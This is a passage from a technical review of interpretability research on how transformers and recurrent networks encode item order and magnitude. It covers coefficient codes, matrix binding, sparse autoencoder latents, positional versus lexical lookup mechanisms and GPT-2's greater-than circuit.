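where $p$ is a sigmoid of an expression that involves both tokens and both positions. The author trained a three-head model with a vocabulary of five tokens to memorise an arbitrary next token for each pair. Its attention weights varied with the pair in an intricate way, and the author found no clear algorithm. Memorising arbitrary pairs gives a model no reason to keep $p$ steady, whereas copying a pair in order might.

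The formula also shows that the head copies a mixture of the two position vectors. If $p$ is the same for every input, this mixture is constant and carries no information about the letters. If $p$ varies, the mixture moves along the direction $\text{pos}_1 - \text{pos}_2$, so it encodes how unevenly the head attended.

### Matrix binding, and a model that does without it

The main alternative, additive matrix binding, represents the pair $(a, b)$ as $M_1 a + M_2 b$, so that an item's direction depends on its place. Mathematically, the coefficient code is a special case of this formula, in which $M_1 = pM$ and $M_2 = qM$ for a single matrix $M$. One head with steady weights always produces this case, because it applies the same OV matrix to everything it attends to. Two heads with OV matrices $O_1$ and $O_2$ give

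$$M_1 = p_1 O_1 + p_2 O_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad M_2 = q_1 O_1 + q_2 O_2$$

A two-head attention layer uses matrix binding when each head attends to a different item, and a coefficient code when both heads split their attention 0.7 to 0.3. The layer can learn either scheme or something in between, so it takes experiments to find out which one it uses.

*Order by Scale* studies a controlled attention-only transformer on a task that a later paper describes as ordered bigram copying, in which the model must reproduce two tokens in the order it read them. The evidence favoured a weighted sum of the two tokens' vectors over matrix binding, the mechanism the researchers had expected from earlier theory. They present the result as the first controlled demonstration of a relative-magnitude mechanism in attention-only transformers.

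How surprising this result is depends on the architecture. If only one head can write to the vector that holds the pair, and its inputs are plain sums of token and position vectors, its output must be a weighted sum. The result would reveal more about training if the model had several heads available and still gave the two items parallel directions. To check whether the directions are parallel, one can fit $M_1$ and $M_2$ to the model's activations and see whether one matrix is a multiple of the other. For weights of 0.7 and 0.3, one matrix should be 3/7 of the other.

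The finding also concerns order in the input, so it does not show that attention-only models compare entities' sizes this way. The researchers plan to remove the constraints on their setting and look for the mechanism in large language models. Their motivating examples include "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand", where a model must keep track of who lives where. Models may not use a code for order in such cases, since a two-layer attention-only model in *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* instead looks up facts by adding entity and relation vectors.

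Nested structures are one place where the two schemes clearly differ in power. Wattenberg and Viégas show how matrix binding can represent a tree, by applying $M_1$ to each left branch and $M_2$ to each right branch, again and again. This works because $M_1 M_2$ is generally different from $M_2 M_1$. Coefficients are ordinary numbers, for which the order of multiplication makes no difference. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the nested pair ((A, B), (C, D)) becomes

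$$0.49a + 0.21b + 0.21c + 0.09d$$

and swapping B and C leaves the sum unchanged. A model could avoid this by using different weights at each level of the tree, but it could not simply reuse one pair of weights as it can reuse one pair of matrices.

### Reading out the first and second items

Reading out the first item is easy. If the vocabulary's vectors are roughly perpendicular and equally long, an unembedding that copies each item gives A the largest logit, 0.7, while B gets 0.3 and every other letter gets a logit near zero.

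The second item is harder to read out because its weight falls between the first item's weight and the zero weight of the absent letters. Reversing the signs does not help, because A's logit becomes −0.7 and B's −0.3 while the absent letters stay at zero, which is now the highest logit. If the vocabulary has at least three letters and every pair uses the same two weights, no linear readout can pick out the second item for every pair.

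To see why, let $s$ be the average amount that a letter's vector adds to its own logit, and $o$ the average amount that it adds to another letter's logit. For the second letter to beat the first in every pair, the averages must satisfy

$$0.7o + 0.3s > 0.7s + 0.3o$$

which means $o > s$. For the second letter to beat every absent letter, they must satisfy

$$0.7o + 0.3s > 0.7o + 0.3o$$

which means $s > o$. Both cannot be true, whatever vectors and readout the model learns.

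A model that reads its own outputs can avoid this problem. After it answers A, the residual stream at the next position contains the embedding of A. The direct path to the logits can lower A's logit by $k$, while an attention head adds the stored vector $0.7a + 0.3b$. The logits are then $0.7 - k$ for A and 0.3 for B, so B wins if $k$ is above 0.4. For the input "A, A", A's logit is $1 - k$ and every other letter's is 0, so the model correctly answers A again if $k$ is below 1. Any $k$ between 0.4 and 1 therefore works for both inputs. With $k = 0.7$, the model exactly cancels the first item's contribution to the logits, leaving only the second item's contribution of 0.3.

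This design would work, but a trained model may use a different one. For instance, a later attention layer could weight the stored vector differently depending on its contents, which would make the readout nonlinear.

The model doesn't need a coefficient code to copy the letters if each output position can attend to the original letter it has to produce. The code becomes useful when the pair has to pass through a single vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* gives transformers trained on graph problems as an example of models that compress structured sequences into fixed-size vectors.

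### An absolute code in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks have to fit the sequence so far into one state vector. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues found that gated recurrent units (GRUs) can do this with "onion" representations. In a GRU, a learned gate controls how much of each new token enters each part of the state. In the small GRUs, all the gates closed gradually over the sequence, so later symbols entered at smaller and smaller scales.

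Suppose the scales are 1, 1/4 and 1/16. The sequence "A, B, C" becomes

$$a + \tfrac{1}{4}b + \tfrac{1}{16}c$$

The symbol A is the strongest in the state, so the network outputs A. It then reads A back in and removes $a$ from the state, which leaves B as the strongest. The network continues in this way until it has repeated the sequence. The second answer in the design above relies on the same method.

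The researchers' experiments support this account. In networks with 64 state dimensions, a linear probe and an MLP probe both failed to read the sequence from the final state when they had to predict all positions at once, but probes succeeded when they used each predicted symbol to find the next. The edits described earlier also depended on scale, and their success rate in these networks fell from 87% to 21% when the researchers restricted how the scale could vary with position.

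Networks with a 64-dimensional state may use the onion code because they lack space for separate directions. Giving each of 30 symbols its own direction at each of up to nine positions would take up to 270 directions, while the onion code needs only 30. Edits based on scale also worked 94% of the time on the 1,024-dimension networks, which have separate directions, possibly because these networks also closed their gates in sequence. A successful edit therefore does not prove that a model uses only the code the edit assumes.

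An onion code uses absolute magnitudes, so it can distinguish inputs that a softmax average would merge. With the scales above, "A" gives $a$ and "A, A" gives $1.25a$. But a transformer that normalises its vectors would rescale both to the same length and lose the difference, though it would preserve a ratio of 0.7 to 0.3 between weights. Csordás and colleagues think similar representations could emerge in transformers but did not test this. They also point out that an onion code suits reading items out in order or in reverse but cannot provide access to an arbitrary position.

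### What a sparse autoencoder does with the coefficients

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on vectors produced by matrix binding should find two latents for each item, one for each place. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. An analyst could then tell the items' order by checking which latents are active. With a coefficient code, the simplest outcome is that the SAE finds one latent per item, with a value that depends on the item's place.

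The training of an SAE can distort these values. Many SAEs add a penalty proportional to the total activation, which encourages most latents to stay at zero. If a latent's true coefficient is $c$, the SAE minimises

$$(z - c)^2 + \lambda z$$

over values of $z$ that are not negative, and the best choice is $c - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.2$, coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.6 and 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.6$, they become 0.4 and 0, and the second item disappears.

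*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents* studies a transformer trained on the ordered copying task. In one SAE, one latent's value had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first input than to the second. For 98% of the latents, the absolute value of this correlation was below 0.004.

The correlation also implies that the difference in attention varies between inputs, since a constant cannot be correlated with anything. The model therefore cannot be using the same weights, such as 0.7 and 0.3, for every pair. Its attention presumably depends partly on the tokens, as in the example with coefficients of 0.95 and 0.76.

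The latent may be tracking the mixture of position vectors in the head's output, which changes with the difference in attention in the same direction for every pair. If so, the model would have something closer to a shared direction for order than the pure coefficient code suggests, although a later layer would still have to combine it with the tokens' identities. Removing the position vectors from the head's output and retraining the SAE would test this.

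The other latents may still carry information about order, despite their near-zero correlations. Consider a latent that is 0.7 when A comes first, 0.3 when A comes second and 0 when A is absent. Its value determines A's position, but it need not be correlated with the overall difference in attention, and it is 0 on most inputs.

### Swapping outputs by scaling one latent

To test whether the latent affects the answer, the researchers scaled its value. Scaling it swapped 49.8% of all outputs, and 77.8% of those where the latent was active. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because it shows that changing the latent's value can reverse the order the model reports.

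The two percentages also imply that the latent is active on 64% of outputs (49.8 divided by 77.8), since scaling has no effect when the latent is zero. On the other 36%, the order has to come from somewhere else, such as other latents or the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. SAE activations usually cannot be negative, so a latent that tracks a difference in attention may be positive when the difference favors one entity and zero when it favors the other. To change the answer when the latent is zero, an experimenter would have to add to it instead of multiplying it.

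If the model's readout were linear, scaling a single latent by one common factor could swap at most half of all outputs, assuming both orders are equally common and the two letters differ. This is because the scaling pushes the vector in the same direction on every input. For a given pair of letters, a push that favours B over A can turn "A, B" into "B, A", but it cannot also turn "B, A" into "A, B". The measured 49.8% is just below this limit, which may be a coincidence because the model's readout need not be linear. Still, a result near 50% is compatible with the latent having as much control over the order as one direction can have.

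An analysis of which latents are active would miss this effect, since scaling an active latent by a positive factor leaves it active. Such analyses are common. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) defines an activation's "signature" as its set of active latents, and offers preliminary evidence from natural text and a toy model that these sets are a meaningful unit of analysis. For a pure coefficient code, the signature would identify the two letters but not their order, which is one bit of information. With three different letters, it would not distinguish between the six possible orders.

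A larger SAE might hide the problem by learning a separate latent for each ordered pair. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $0.7a + 0.3b$ has a length of 0.76, so a latent pointing in that direction can represent it with an activation of 0.76. Separate latents for A and B need a total activation of 1. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the pair latent, and "A, B" and "B, A" would then activate different latents. Covering every ordered pair of $n$ letters takes $n(n-1)$ latents, or 650 for the alphabet. An analyst who saw only those latents could conclude that the model has a separate feature for each ordered pair, when it has 26 vectors and a pair of unequal weights.

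## Telling position, identity and magnitude apart

A model can correctly answer "Is A larger than B?" without comparing the two sizes. If its training questions usually named the larger item first, it can do well by always answering "yes", which is a positional mechanism. If the pair has appeared before, the model can use a lexical mechanism, finding the match and copying the answer, as the transitive-inference model with an induction circuit did. In this section, "magnitude" means an entity's size or rank unless the text explicitly refers to coefficients.

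The most developed tests for separating these mechanisms come from research on retrieval, where a model reads a list of facts and answers a question about one of them. These tasks don't require comparing sizes, but their designs can be adapted to tasks that do.

### Three ways to look up a fact

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies how pretrained language models find an item in such a list. It distinguishes three mechanisms by what the model carries to its last token to find the answer. A positional mechanism carries the place of the relevant fact in the list. A lexical mechanism carries the entity named in the question. A reflexive mechanism carries a pointer to the answer, which the model then follows back to the answer's token.

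All three normally give the same answer, so the researchers built pairs of prompts that pull them apart. In one example, the first prompt lists four facts: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. It asks what Tim loves. The second prompt has Joe loving ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and asks what Ann loves. The experimenter runs the model on the second prompt, copies the last token's residual stream into the run on the first, and looks at the new answer:

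| Mechanism | What the patch carries | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second fact | Jam |
| Lexical | Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| None of these | Nothing relevant | Tea, as before |

The team applied this test to nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists of up to 20 facts. The positional mechanism dominated when the patch pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the answers that fitted none of the mechanisms came from facts close to the patched position, which suggests that the models encode middle positions only roughly. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) found the same pattern when it repeated the positional test on a small Gemma model.

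The order of words within each fact determined whether the lexical or the reflexive mechanism filled the gap. In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" comes after "Tim", so it can store Tim's name, which a later question about Tim can match. But "Tim" comes before "tea", so it cannot store anything about it. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model uses the word "tea" in the question to fetch a pointer to "Tim", then follows it.

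A patch that changes the answer to "pie" might have carried the word "pie" itself. To check this, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", which does not appear in the first prompt. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched at the original layer, but it did when they patched one layer later. The earlier layer therefore held a pointer, which had no target in the first prompt, while the later layer held the answer itself.

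Gur-Arieh and colleagues then fitted a formula for the logit of the answer in fact $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the facts that the three mechanisms point to, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The positional term is a bell curve whose width varies with position in the list, while the other two are single spikes. On one task with Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's answer probabilities, where 1 means identical. A version with only the positional term, modelled as a spike, scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every fact equal probability.

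The mixture varies between models. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the test on 22 models. The positional mechanism had the largest share in all 13 models that use the same rotary position encoding in every layer, and in none of the nine that vary it across layers. In a controlled comparison of 665-million-parameter models, removing position encoding from the layers that attend to the whole context cut the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones from 0.40 to 0.14 in the models trained on shorter contexts. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that the mechanism also varied with training data. Models trained only on text relied on position, while a model also trained on images mainly matched content.

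Other experiments edit position and identity directly. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds separate directions for an item's order and its identity in the vectors that determine attention scores, then changes one or both. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests whether models mark the first and second facts with abstract tags. It estimates each tag by averaging over half of the entities, then swaps the tags on questions about the other half. If the swap changes the answer, the tag cannot depend on a particular token.

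### An attention-only model that looks up facts by identity

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes the clearest lexical mechanism in an attention-only transformer. The model has two layers with two heads each. According to *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by one of the researchers, each prompt contains five to eight facts, and each fact consists of an entity, a relation, a value and a comma. The question gives the relation before the entity, and the model must return the matching value. This reversed order makes it harder to succeed by continuing a repeated phrase. The model answered every test question correctly.

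In the first layer, one head writes an address for each fact at its comma, and the other head writes the value. The address for entity $E$ and relation $R$ is almost exactly a sum:

$$\text{address}(E,R) \approx \mu + u_E + v_R$$

This formula explained 99.8% of the variance between the average address vectors, computed for each of 1,000 entity–relation pairs. A linear probe recovered the pair from an individual address with 100% accuracy. In the second layer, the question's entity and relation form a query that matches the right address.

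A sum is enough for this lookup even though both parts have to match. Suppose all the entity and relation vectors are perpendicular unit vectors, and the query is $b(u_E + v_R)$. Ignoring the shared term $\mu$, the correct fact scores $2b$, a fact with only the right entity or only the right relation scores $b$, and any other fact scores 0. If $b$ is large, the softmax concentrates attention on the correct fact. In the trained model, the correct fact had the highest score in every test prompt, with an average lead of about 103 over the second-highest.

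To test the mechanism, the researchers copied the address that matched the question onto a different fact. The model became uncertain, as expected if two facts now had equally good addresses. When they also corrupted the original address, the model returned the other fact's value. The average difference between the two values' logits went from 24.46 in favour of the original to 24.49 in favour of the other. The answer changed when the matching address was moved to a new place in the list, so the model was not simply reading from a fixed position. No ordinary prompt would have a wrong address at the correct fact, but the clean reversal is still strong evidence that the address controls retrieval.

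The researchers also trained SAEs on the model's activations. Their reconstructions preserved full task accuracy, but the SAEs did not produce one clean latent for each full address. In the residual stream after the first layer, the best latent for each pair averaged an F1 score of 0.195. F1 combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of relevant cases it catches, and a perfect detector scores 1.

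This low score is partly expected, because a sum does not need a separate direction for every pair. If the 1,000 pairs come from 100 entities and 10 relations, a perfect latent for one entity would be active on ten pairs. As a detector of any one of them, it would have a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.18. The scores for entities and relations separately are more informative. At the output of the head that writes the address, the best latents averaged 0.585 for entities and 0.778 for relations, while linear probes recovered both perfectly. The SAEs therefore missed some of the additive structure, a mild case of what Wattenberg and Viégas call dark matter, meaning information that a method for finding features systematically hides.

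### One attention layer can learn either solution

The lookup task above requires matching by content. When a task allows more than one solution, the same architecture can settle on different ones. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) derives the form of the best solutions for a single attention layer without an MLP, though the derivation is not fully rigorous because it assumes that a related algorithm converges. Here, "semantic" attention depends on the tokens' contents.

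The layer has to reproduce a target that mixes its input tokens according to the weights

$$(1-\omega)\,\text{softmax}(\text{content scores}) + \omega A$$

where $A$ is a fixed table that depends only on position. When $\omega$ is 0, the target depends only on content, and when $\omega$ is 1, it depends only on position. For a wide range of values in between, the training loss has two minima. At one, the learned weights align with the position vectors and ignore the target's content direction. At the other, the reverse holds.

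Which minimum is lower depends on the number of training examples relative to the dimension of the token vectors. With little data, the positional solution fits better, and above a sharp threshold, the semantic one does. The threshold rises with $\omega$ because a higher $\omega$ weakens the content signal. For $\omega = 0.3$, the case the researchers plot in detail, the positional solution did worse on new data than a simple linear model with fixed mixing weights, so dot-product attention outperformed the linear model only once it had learned the semantic solution.

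These results describe which solutions exist more than they predict which one training will find. The researchers reached each minimum by starting gradient descent close to it. From random starting weights, training could end at either minimum or get stuck elsewhere.

They also trained a small transformer to read 15 letters and output, for each letter, how many times it occurs. They forced its attention to use either only position or only content, and both versions scored above 99.8% accuracy on new sequences. When they lifted the restriction and trained further, each version kept its solution. The positional version relies on an MLP to count after attention has mixed the tokens, so this solution might not work without the MLP. Still, the example shows why we can't identify a model's mechanism from its accuracy alone.

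### What swapping tokens reveals about a head

In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) propose testing individual heads directly by rearranging the tokens a head can attend to and observing how its attention scores change. The head acts positionally on that input if each position keeps its score whatever token it holds, and symbolically if each score moves with its token.

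Consider again a head whose score for an item is the sum of a token part and a position part. Let $\delta$ be A's advantage over B, and $\tau$ the first position's advantage over the second. Swapping A and B changes the score at each position by $\delta$ and the score of each token by $\tau$, ignoring signs. The head is purely positional when $\delta = 0$ and purely symbolic when $\tau = 0$. If both are zero, the two scores must be equal. The researchers prove a general version of this, which for two items reduces to

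$$\frac{(\delta+\tau)^2}{4} \le \frac{\delta^2+\tau^2}{2}$$

The left side is the variance of the two scores for the order "A, B". A head that is nearly positional and nearly symbolic therefore has to spread its attention almost evenly.

The paper also gives tasks for one-layer attention-only models that require either positional or symbolic behaviour. A symbolic head cannot output the item at a position given by a number, and a positional head with a simple readout cannot find an item by its label. Finding the last occurrence of a repeated label requires a mixture of the two. A follow-up on larger models, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026), found that accuracy peaked once heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. Models also generalised to longer inputs more reliably on tasks that used symbolic lookup.

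The test has two limitations for size comparison. The first is that it does not distinguish a symbolic head that scores tokens by size from one that scores them by arbitrary identity, because both kinds of score move when the tokens swap places. Telling them apart requires checking whether the scores rise steadily with size, preferably on tokens or pairs that did not appear together in training.

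Second, the test covers only the QK circuit. The single head described earlier, which attends by size and copies position, counts as symbolic even though its output is about position. The pair of heads that attend by position count as positional, even though together they compare sizes by subtracting one number's size from the other's. An analysis of a comparison task has to test what the heads write as well as where they attend.

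### Two heads with separate roles

A small study shows how these roles can divide between heads. In indirect object identification, a model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduces this task to three names and a marker. The model must output "Mary" after "John Mary John" and "John" after "John Mary Mary". The models have no MLP layers or normalisation, and the vocabulary contains six names.

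A one-layer model with one head learned to favour the two names in the input, but gave each a probability of about 50%. A model with two heads got every sequence right.

One head fails if its attention depends only on position. Let its weights on the three names be $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. For "A, B, B", the model must give A a higher logit than names that are absent, so on average a name has to raise its own logit more than it raises other names' logits. The model must also give A a higher logit than B, which then requires $p_1 > p_2 + p_3$. For "A, B, A", the same reasoning requires $p_2 > p_1 + p_3$. Adding the two inequalities gives $0 > 2p_3$, which is impossible. Some heads whose attention also depends on the names might avoid this problem, but Adhikari's trained head attended about equally to the first two names and did not avoid it.

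With two heads, one can support both names while the other suppresses the repeated one. In the trained model, the first head's output pointed mostly along the sum of the two names' vectors (correct plus incorrect), and the second's pointed mostly along their difference (correct minus incorrect). Adding the two outputs cancels the incorrect name. The separation was not perfect, since the second head's output also had a component along the sum.

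Adhikari then replaced every name's embedding with the average of all six, so the model could distinguish the names only by position. The first head still attended about equally to the first two names, so its attention is positional. The second head still attended most to the third name, but with the real embeddings it had also attended to whichever of the first two names differed from the third, so it uses both position and identity. The same edit could show whether a head in a number-comparison model attends by size. If the head's attention stays the same when every number's embedding is replaced with their average, size did not determine it.

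Models retrained without position embeddings reached only about 70% accuracy, although the task can in principle be solved without order because the answer is always the name that occurs once. The drop therefore shows what training found without positions and does not measure how much the original model used them. The study also has no held-out sequences, since every training batch contained all 60 possible inputs. The perfect score could come from a general rule or from 60 memorised answers, so the evidence for a rule has to come from the analysis of the heads.

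### Predictions for "Is A larger than B?"

The same approach can distinguish four possible mechanisms for comparison. Suppose five entities, A to E, are ordered from largest to smallest, and a model was trained only on neighbouring pairs. It correctly answers "yes" to "Is A larger than B?". The predictions below follow from the definitions and formulas in this and earlier sections, not from a published experiment.

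| Mechanism | Swap the order | Substitute an entity of equal rank | Test an unseen distant pair | Rescale one entity's vector | Vary the rank gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot position | Still "yes", now wrong | No change | "Yes", right only if the larger comes first | No change | No change |
| Memorised pair | Right only if the reversed pair was in training | No stored answer | No stored answer | The match weakens, with no threshold set by rank | No effect of the gap itself |
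| Rank on a line | Answer flips | No change | Right, with a larger margin | Answer can flip, at a factor that depends on the two ranks | Margin grows with the gap |
| Coefficient code | Answer flips | No change if the earlier comparison still works | Depends on the earlier comparison | Answer flips at the same factor for every pair | No change |

The coefficient row assumes that the larger entity's vector always gets a weight of 0.7 and the smaller one's 0.3. Such a code only stores the result of a comparison. An earlier step in the model must determine which entity gets 0.7, and whether this works for a new pair depends on that step. If the weights instead mark which item came first, as they do in *Order by Scale*, swapping the items also swaps their weights. A model that answered from those weights alone would respond to the swap as the slot-position mechanism does.

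For example, suppose A to E have the rank scores 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. For "Is A larger than B?", a model that compares ranks gets a margin of 2 − 1 = 1 and answers "yes". Swapping A and B gives −1, so it answers "no". Replacing A with another entity that has a score of 2 leaves the margin at 1, even if that entity never appeared with B in training. For the unseen pair B and E, the margin rises to 3. A model that had only memorised its training pairs could get these last two comparisons right only by luck or partial matching.

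Rescaling distinguishes the rank line from the coefficient code. If we multiply A's vector by $k$, the rank margin becomes $2k - 1$, and the answer flips when $k$ falls below 0.5. For B and C, multiplying B's vector gives a margin of $k$, which shrinks but never changes sign. Multiplying C's vector has no effect because its score is zero. For D and E, multiplying D's vector gives a margin of $2 - k$, so the model ranks D below E when $k$ exceeds 2.

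Assume the coefficient code uses perpendicular unit vectors. Multiplying the larger entity's part of the stored sum by $k$ then gives a reading of $0.7k$ for that entity and 0.3 for the smaller one. For every pair, the answer flips when $k$ falls below 3/7, or about 0.43, and enlarging the part never flips it.

A head that attends by size produces a third pattern because it combines the first two. Its coefficients depend on the gap in rank, and the flip happens when $k$ falls below $e^{-b(s_A - s_B)}$. With $b = 2$, this threshold is 0.14 for entities one rank apart and 0.002 for entities three ranks apart. The experimenter has to rescale the entity's contribution to the head's output after the attention weights are set, because rescaling the input embedding would also change the attention scores.

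No single test is enough to identify the mechanism. Swapping the order of the entities rules out a model that always answers by position, but a model that has memorised both orders still passes. Better performance at larger gaps is consistent with both a representation that orders entities along a line by rank and an attention head that attends by size. Substituting entities of equal rank and using unseen pairs test whether the model has general knowledge of rank, and rescaling then tests how it represents that knowledge.

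### How a good result can mislead

These predictions can still fail if one mechanism can produce the same results as another on the data used. The simplest case is a list sorted by size, where each entity's position gives its rank and a model can answer by comparing positions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that positional signals are precise at the ends of a list and blur into neighbouring places in the middle. In a sorted list, this could make distant pairs easier to compare than close ones, and pairs with an end item easier than middle pairs. Both patterns are usually taken as signs of a rank line. Shuffling the list independently of size breaks the link between position and rank.

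Token frequency can cause a similar problem. Small numbers appear more often than large ones in ordinary text, so a direction that seems to encode size may partly encode frequency. In the max-of-four task, large numbers are more common as answers. When four numbers from 0 to 63 are chosen at random, the maximum is 63 in about 6.1% of lists and 6 in only 0.0066%. A model that generally favors common answers would therefore seem to prefer large numbers. One remedy is to assign ranks to arbitrary tokens at random, balance how often each token appears, and repeat the training with different assignments.

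With neighbouring pairs, as with the induction-circuit model, correct answers about the first and last items do not necessarily reflect any order among the rest. Tests should therefore report results on pairs from the middle separately.

Probes can find information that hardly affects the answer. In one of the small models Enouen and Galhotra studied, a linear probe predicted each answer's place in a list of 20 with 94.8% accuracy. But when they patched the last token's vector at the same layer, only 17.6% of answers followed position, while 56.6% followed the lexical mechanism, which relies on identity. The probe read the tokens in the list and the patch changed the last token, so the results describe different vectors. They still show that a model can represent position clearly and answer mostly by identity. Similarly, a probe that predicts size with 95% accuracy would not establish that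 the model uses size to make comparisons.

Rescaling can create vectors that the model never normally produces. Multiplying A's part of $0.7a + 0.3b$ by 0.4 gives $0.28a + 0.3b$. The coefficients no longer add up to one, and if $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the length falls from 0.76 to 0.41. If a later layer normalises the vector, the coefficient on $b$ rises from 0.39 to 0.73 even though the experimenter edited only A. A changed answer might come from this side effect. Swapping the two coefficients to give $0.3a + 0.7b$ is a better first test because it preserves their sum and the vector's length. The same concern applies to the experiment that scaled a graded latent in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*.

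A model may use several mechanisms at once. The sorting model that mixed filtering with summing seemed to do this within a single head. Averaging over all inputs can hide a mechanism that controls the answer for only some of them, such as position, for items at the ends of a list. Disabling one mechanism may also have little effect if another takes over. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the entity that the lexical or reflexive mechanism pointed to, the model used position instead and usually answered from a nearby fact.

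The mechanisms can also change one another's strength. In the same experiments, the lexical signal became stronger when its target was close to the positional signal's target, and weaker when it was close to the reflexive signal's target. Adding up separately measured effects would therefore give wrong predictions for some inputs. Experiments on comparison tasks need to vary position, identity and rank in every combination, and report the results for each combination before averaging them.

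## Comparison in models that have MLP layers

Most language models have MLP layers. An MLP layer can compare two numbers once attention has moved them to the same position, so attention may not have to do the comparison itself. In this section, "magnitude" means a number's size, unless the text refers to coefficients.

### How GPT-2 picks a later year

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it tends to continue with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien tested it on 10,000 such sentences in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023). Their score was the total probability of years after the start year minus the total probability of all other years, and it averaged 81.7%.

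The components responsible were found with path patching, which replaces a component's input along chosen routes through the network and leaves the other routes unchanged. The replacement input came from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, and the score falls if that component matters.

The resulting circuit works in three steps, with layers numbered from 0:

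1. At the last token, seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to the final two digits of the start year. They copy what they find, so for 1732 they raise the logit of "32" itself.
2. The MLP in layer 8 processes this information, mostly for the benefit of later MLPs. Patching its direct route to the logits lowered the score by 14%, while patching its routes through later MLPs lowered it by 39%.
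3. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 raise the years after the start year. The MLP in layer 11 raises roughly the first 50 of them, which limits how long the war can last.

When only this circuit received the real sentence and the rest of the model received the 01 version, the score was still 72.7%. With the inputs reversed, the score fell to −36.6%, so most of the probability went to years that were too early.

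The comparison requires multiple MLP neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. A neuron that raises the logits of all years above 50 can therefore raise them by more or less, but it cannot move the cutoff to 32. Adding up the contributions of the ten most important neurons in layer 10 gives roughly the right cutoff for each start year, and including more neurons sharpens it.

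### Could attention have done this alone?

The year task does not need an MLP. Only one of the two numbers is in the context, and the other is whichever candidate the model outputs. A single head that attends to the start year $s$ could add this amount to the logit of each candidate $y$:

$$\frac{2(s+10)\,y - y^2}{50}$$

Apart from a term that is the same for every candidate, this equals $-(y-s-10)^2/50$, which peaks ten years after the start. For a start year of 32, about 97% of the probability would go to later years. The OV table has rank two, far below the limit of 64 for a GPT-2 head. The attention-only sorting models that used the summing method learned a similar OV table. Training instead produced GPT-2 heads that copy the year, and the MLPs make the comparison.

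The start years also lie in order along a curve in the first two principal components of the inputs to GPT-2's MLPs. But when Hanna and colleagues removed these dimensions, performance hardly changed. Erasing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' outputs lowered the score only to 64.7%. This ordering may therefore contribute little to the answer.

The circuit is also less general than the term "greater than" suggests. It handles price ranges, but it also activates for "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where GPT-2 wrongly predicts a start year after 1732. For "1732 is smaller than 17", GPT-2 repeats 32. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and a general ability to compare numbers.

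Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examined the same task with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers using sparse features. One influential feature promoted years above about 60 regardless of the start year. Another was active only for start years from 6 to 14 and promoted years from about 10 to 30. Many such narrow features, each covering a different range, could together produce the right cutoff. However, Goodfire selected these features using a single sentence about the year 1711, so they provide little evidence of how the model handles a start year such as 1780.

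The comparison does not depend on GPT-2's particular late layers either. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) studies DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2, which lacks layers 9 to 11. DistilGPT-2 kept 87.7% of GPT-2's performance on the year task. This result does not show which components compare years in the smaller model.

### What GPT-2's heads look for

Attending to the start year might involve its size, or it might only require finding the right token. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split each head's attention score into separate terms using singular value decomposition:

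$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_j)$$

Each term compares one direction $u_k$ at the attending position with one direction $v_k$ at the attended position, and $\sigma_k$ sets the strength of the comparison. A GPT-2 head has 64 such terms. The researchers gave each term a weight between 0 and 1 and did the same for the OV and MLP matrices. They then trained the weights to switch off as many directions as possible while preserving the model's output.

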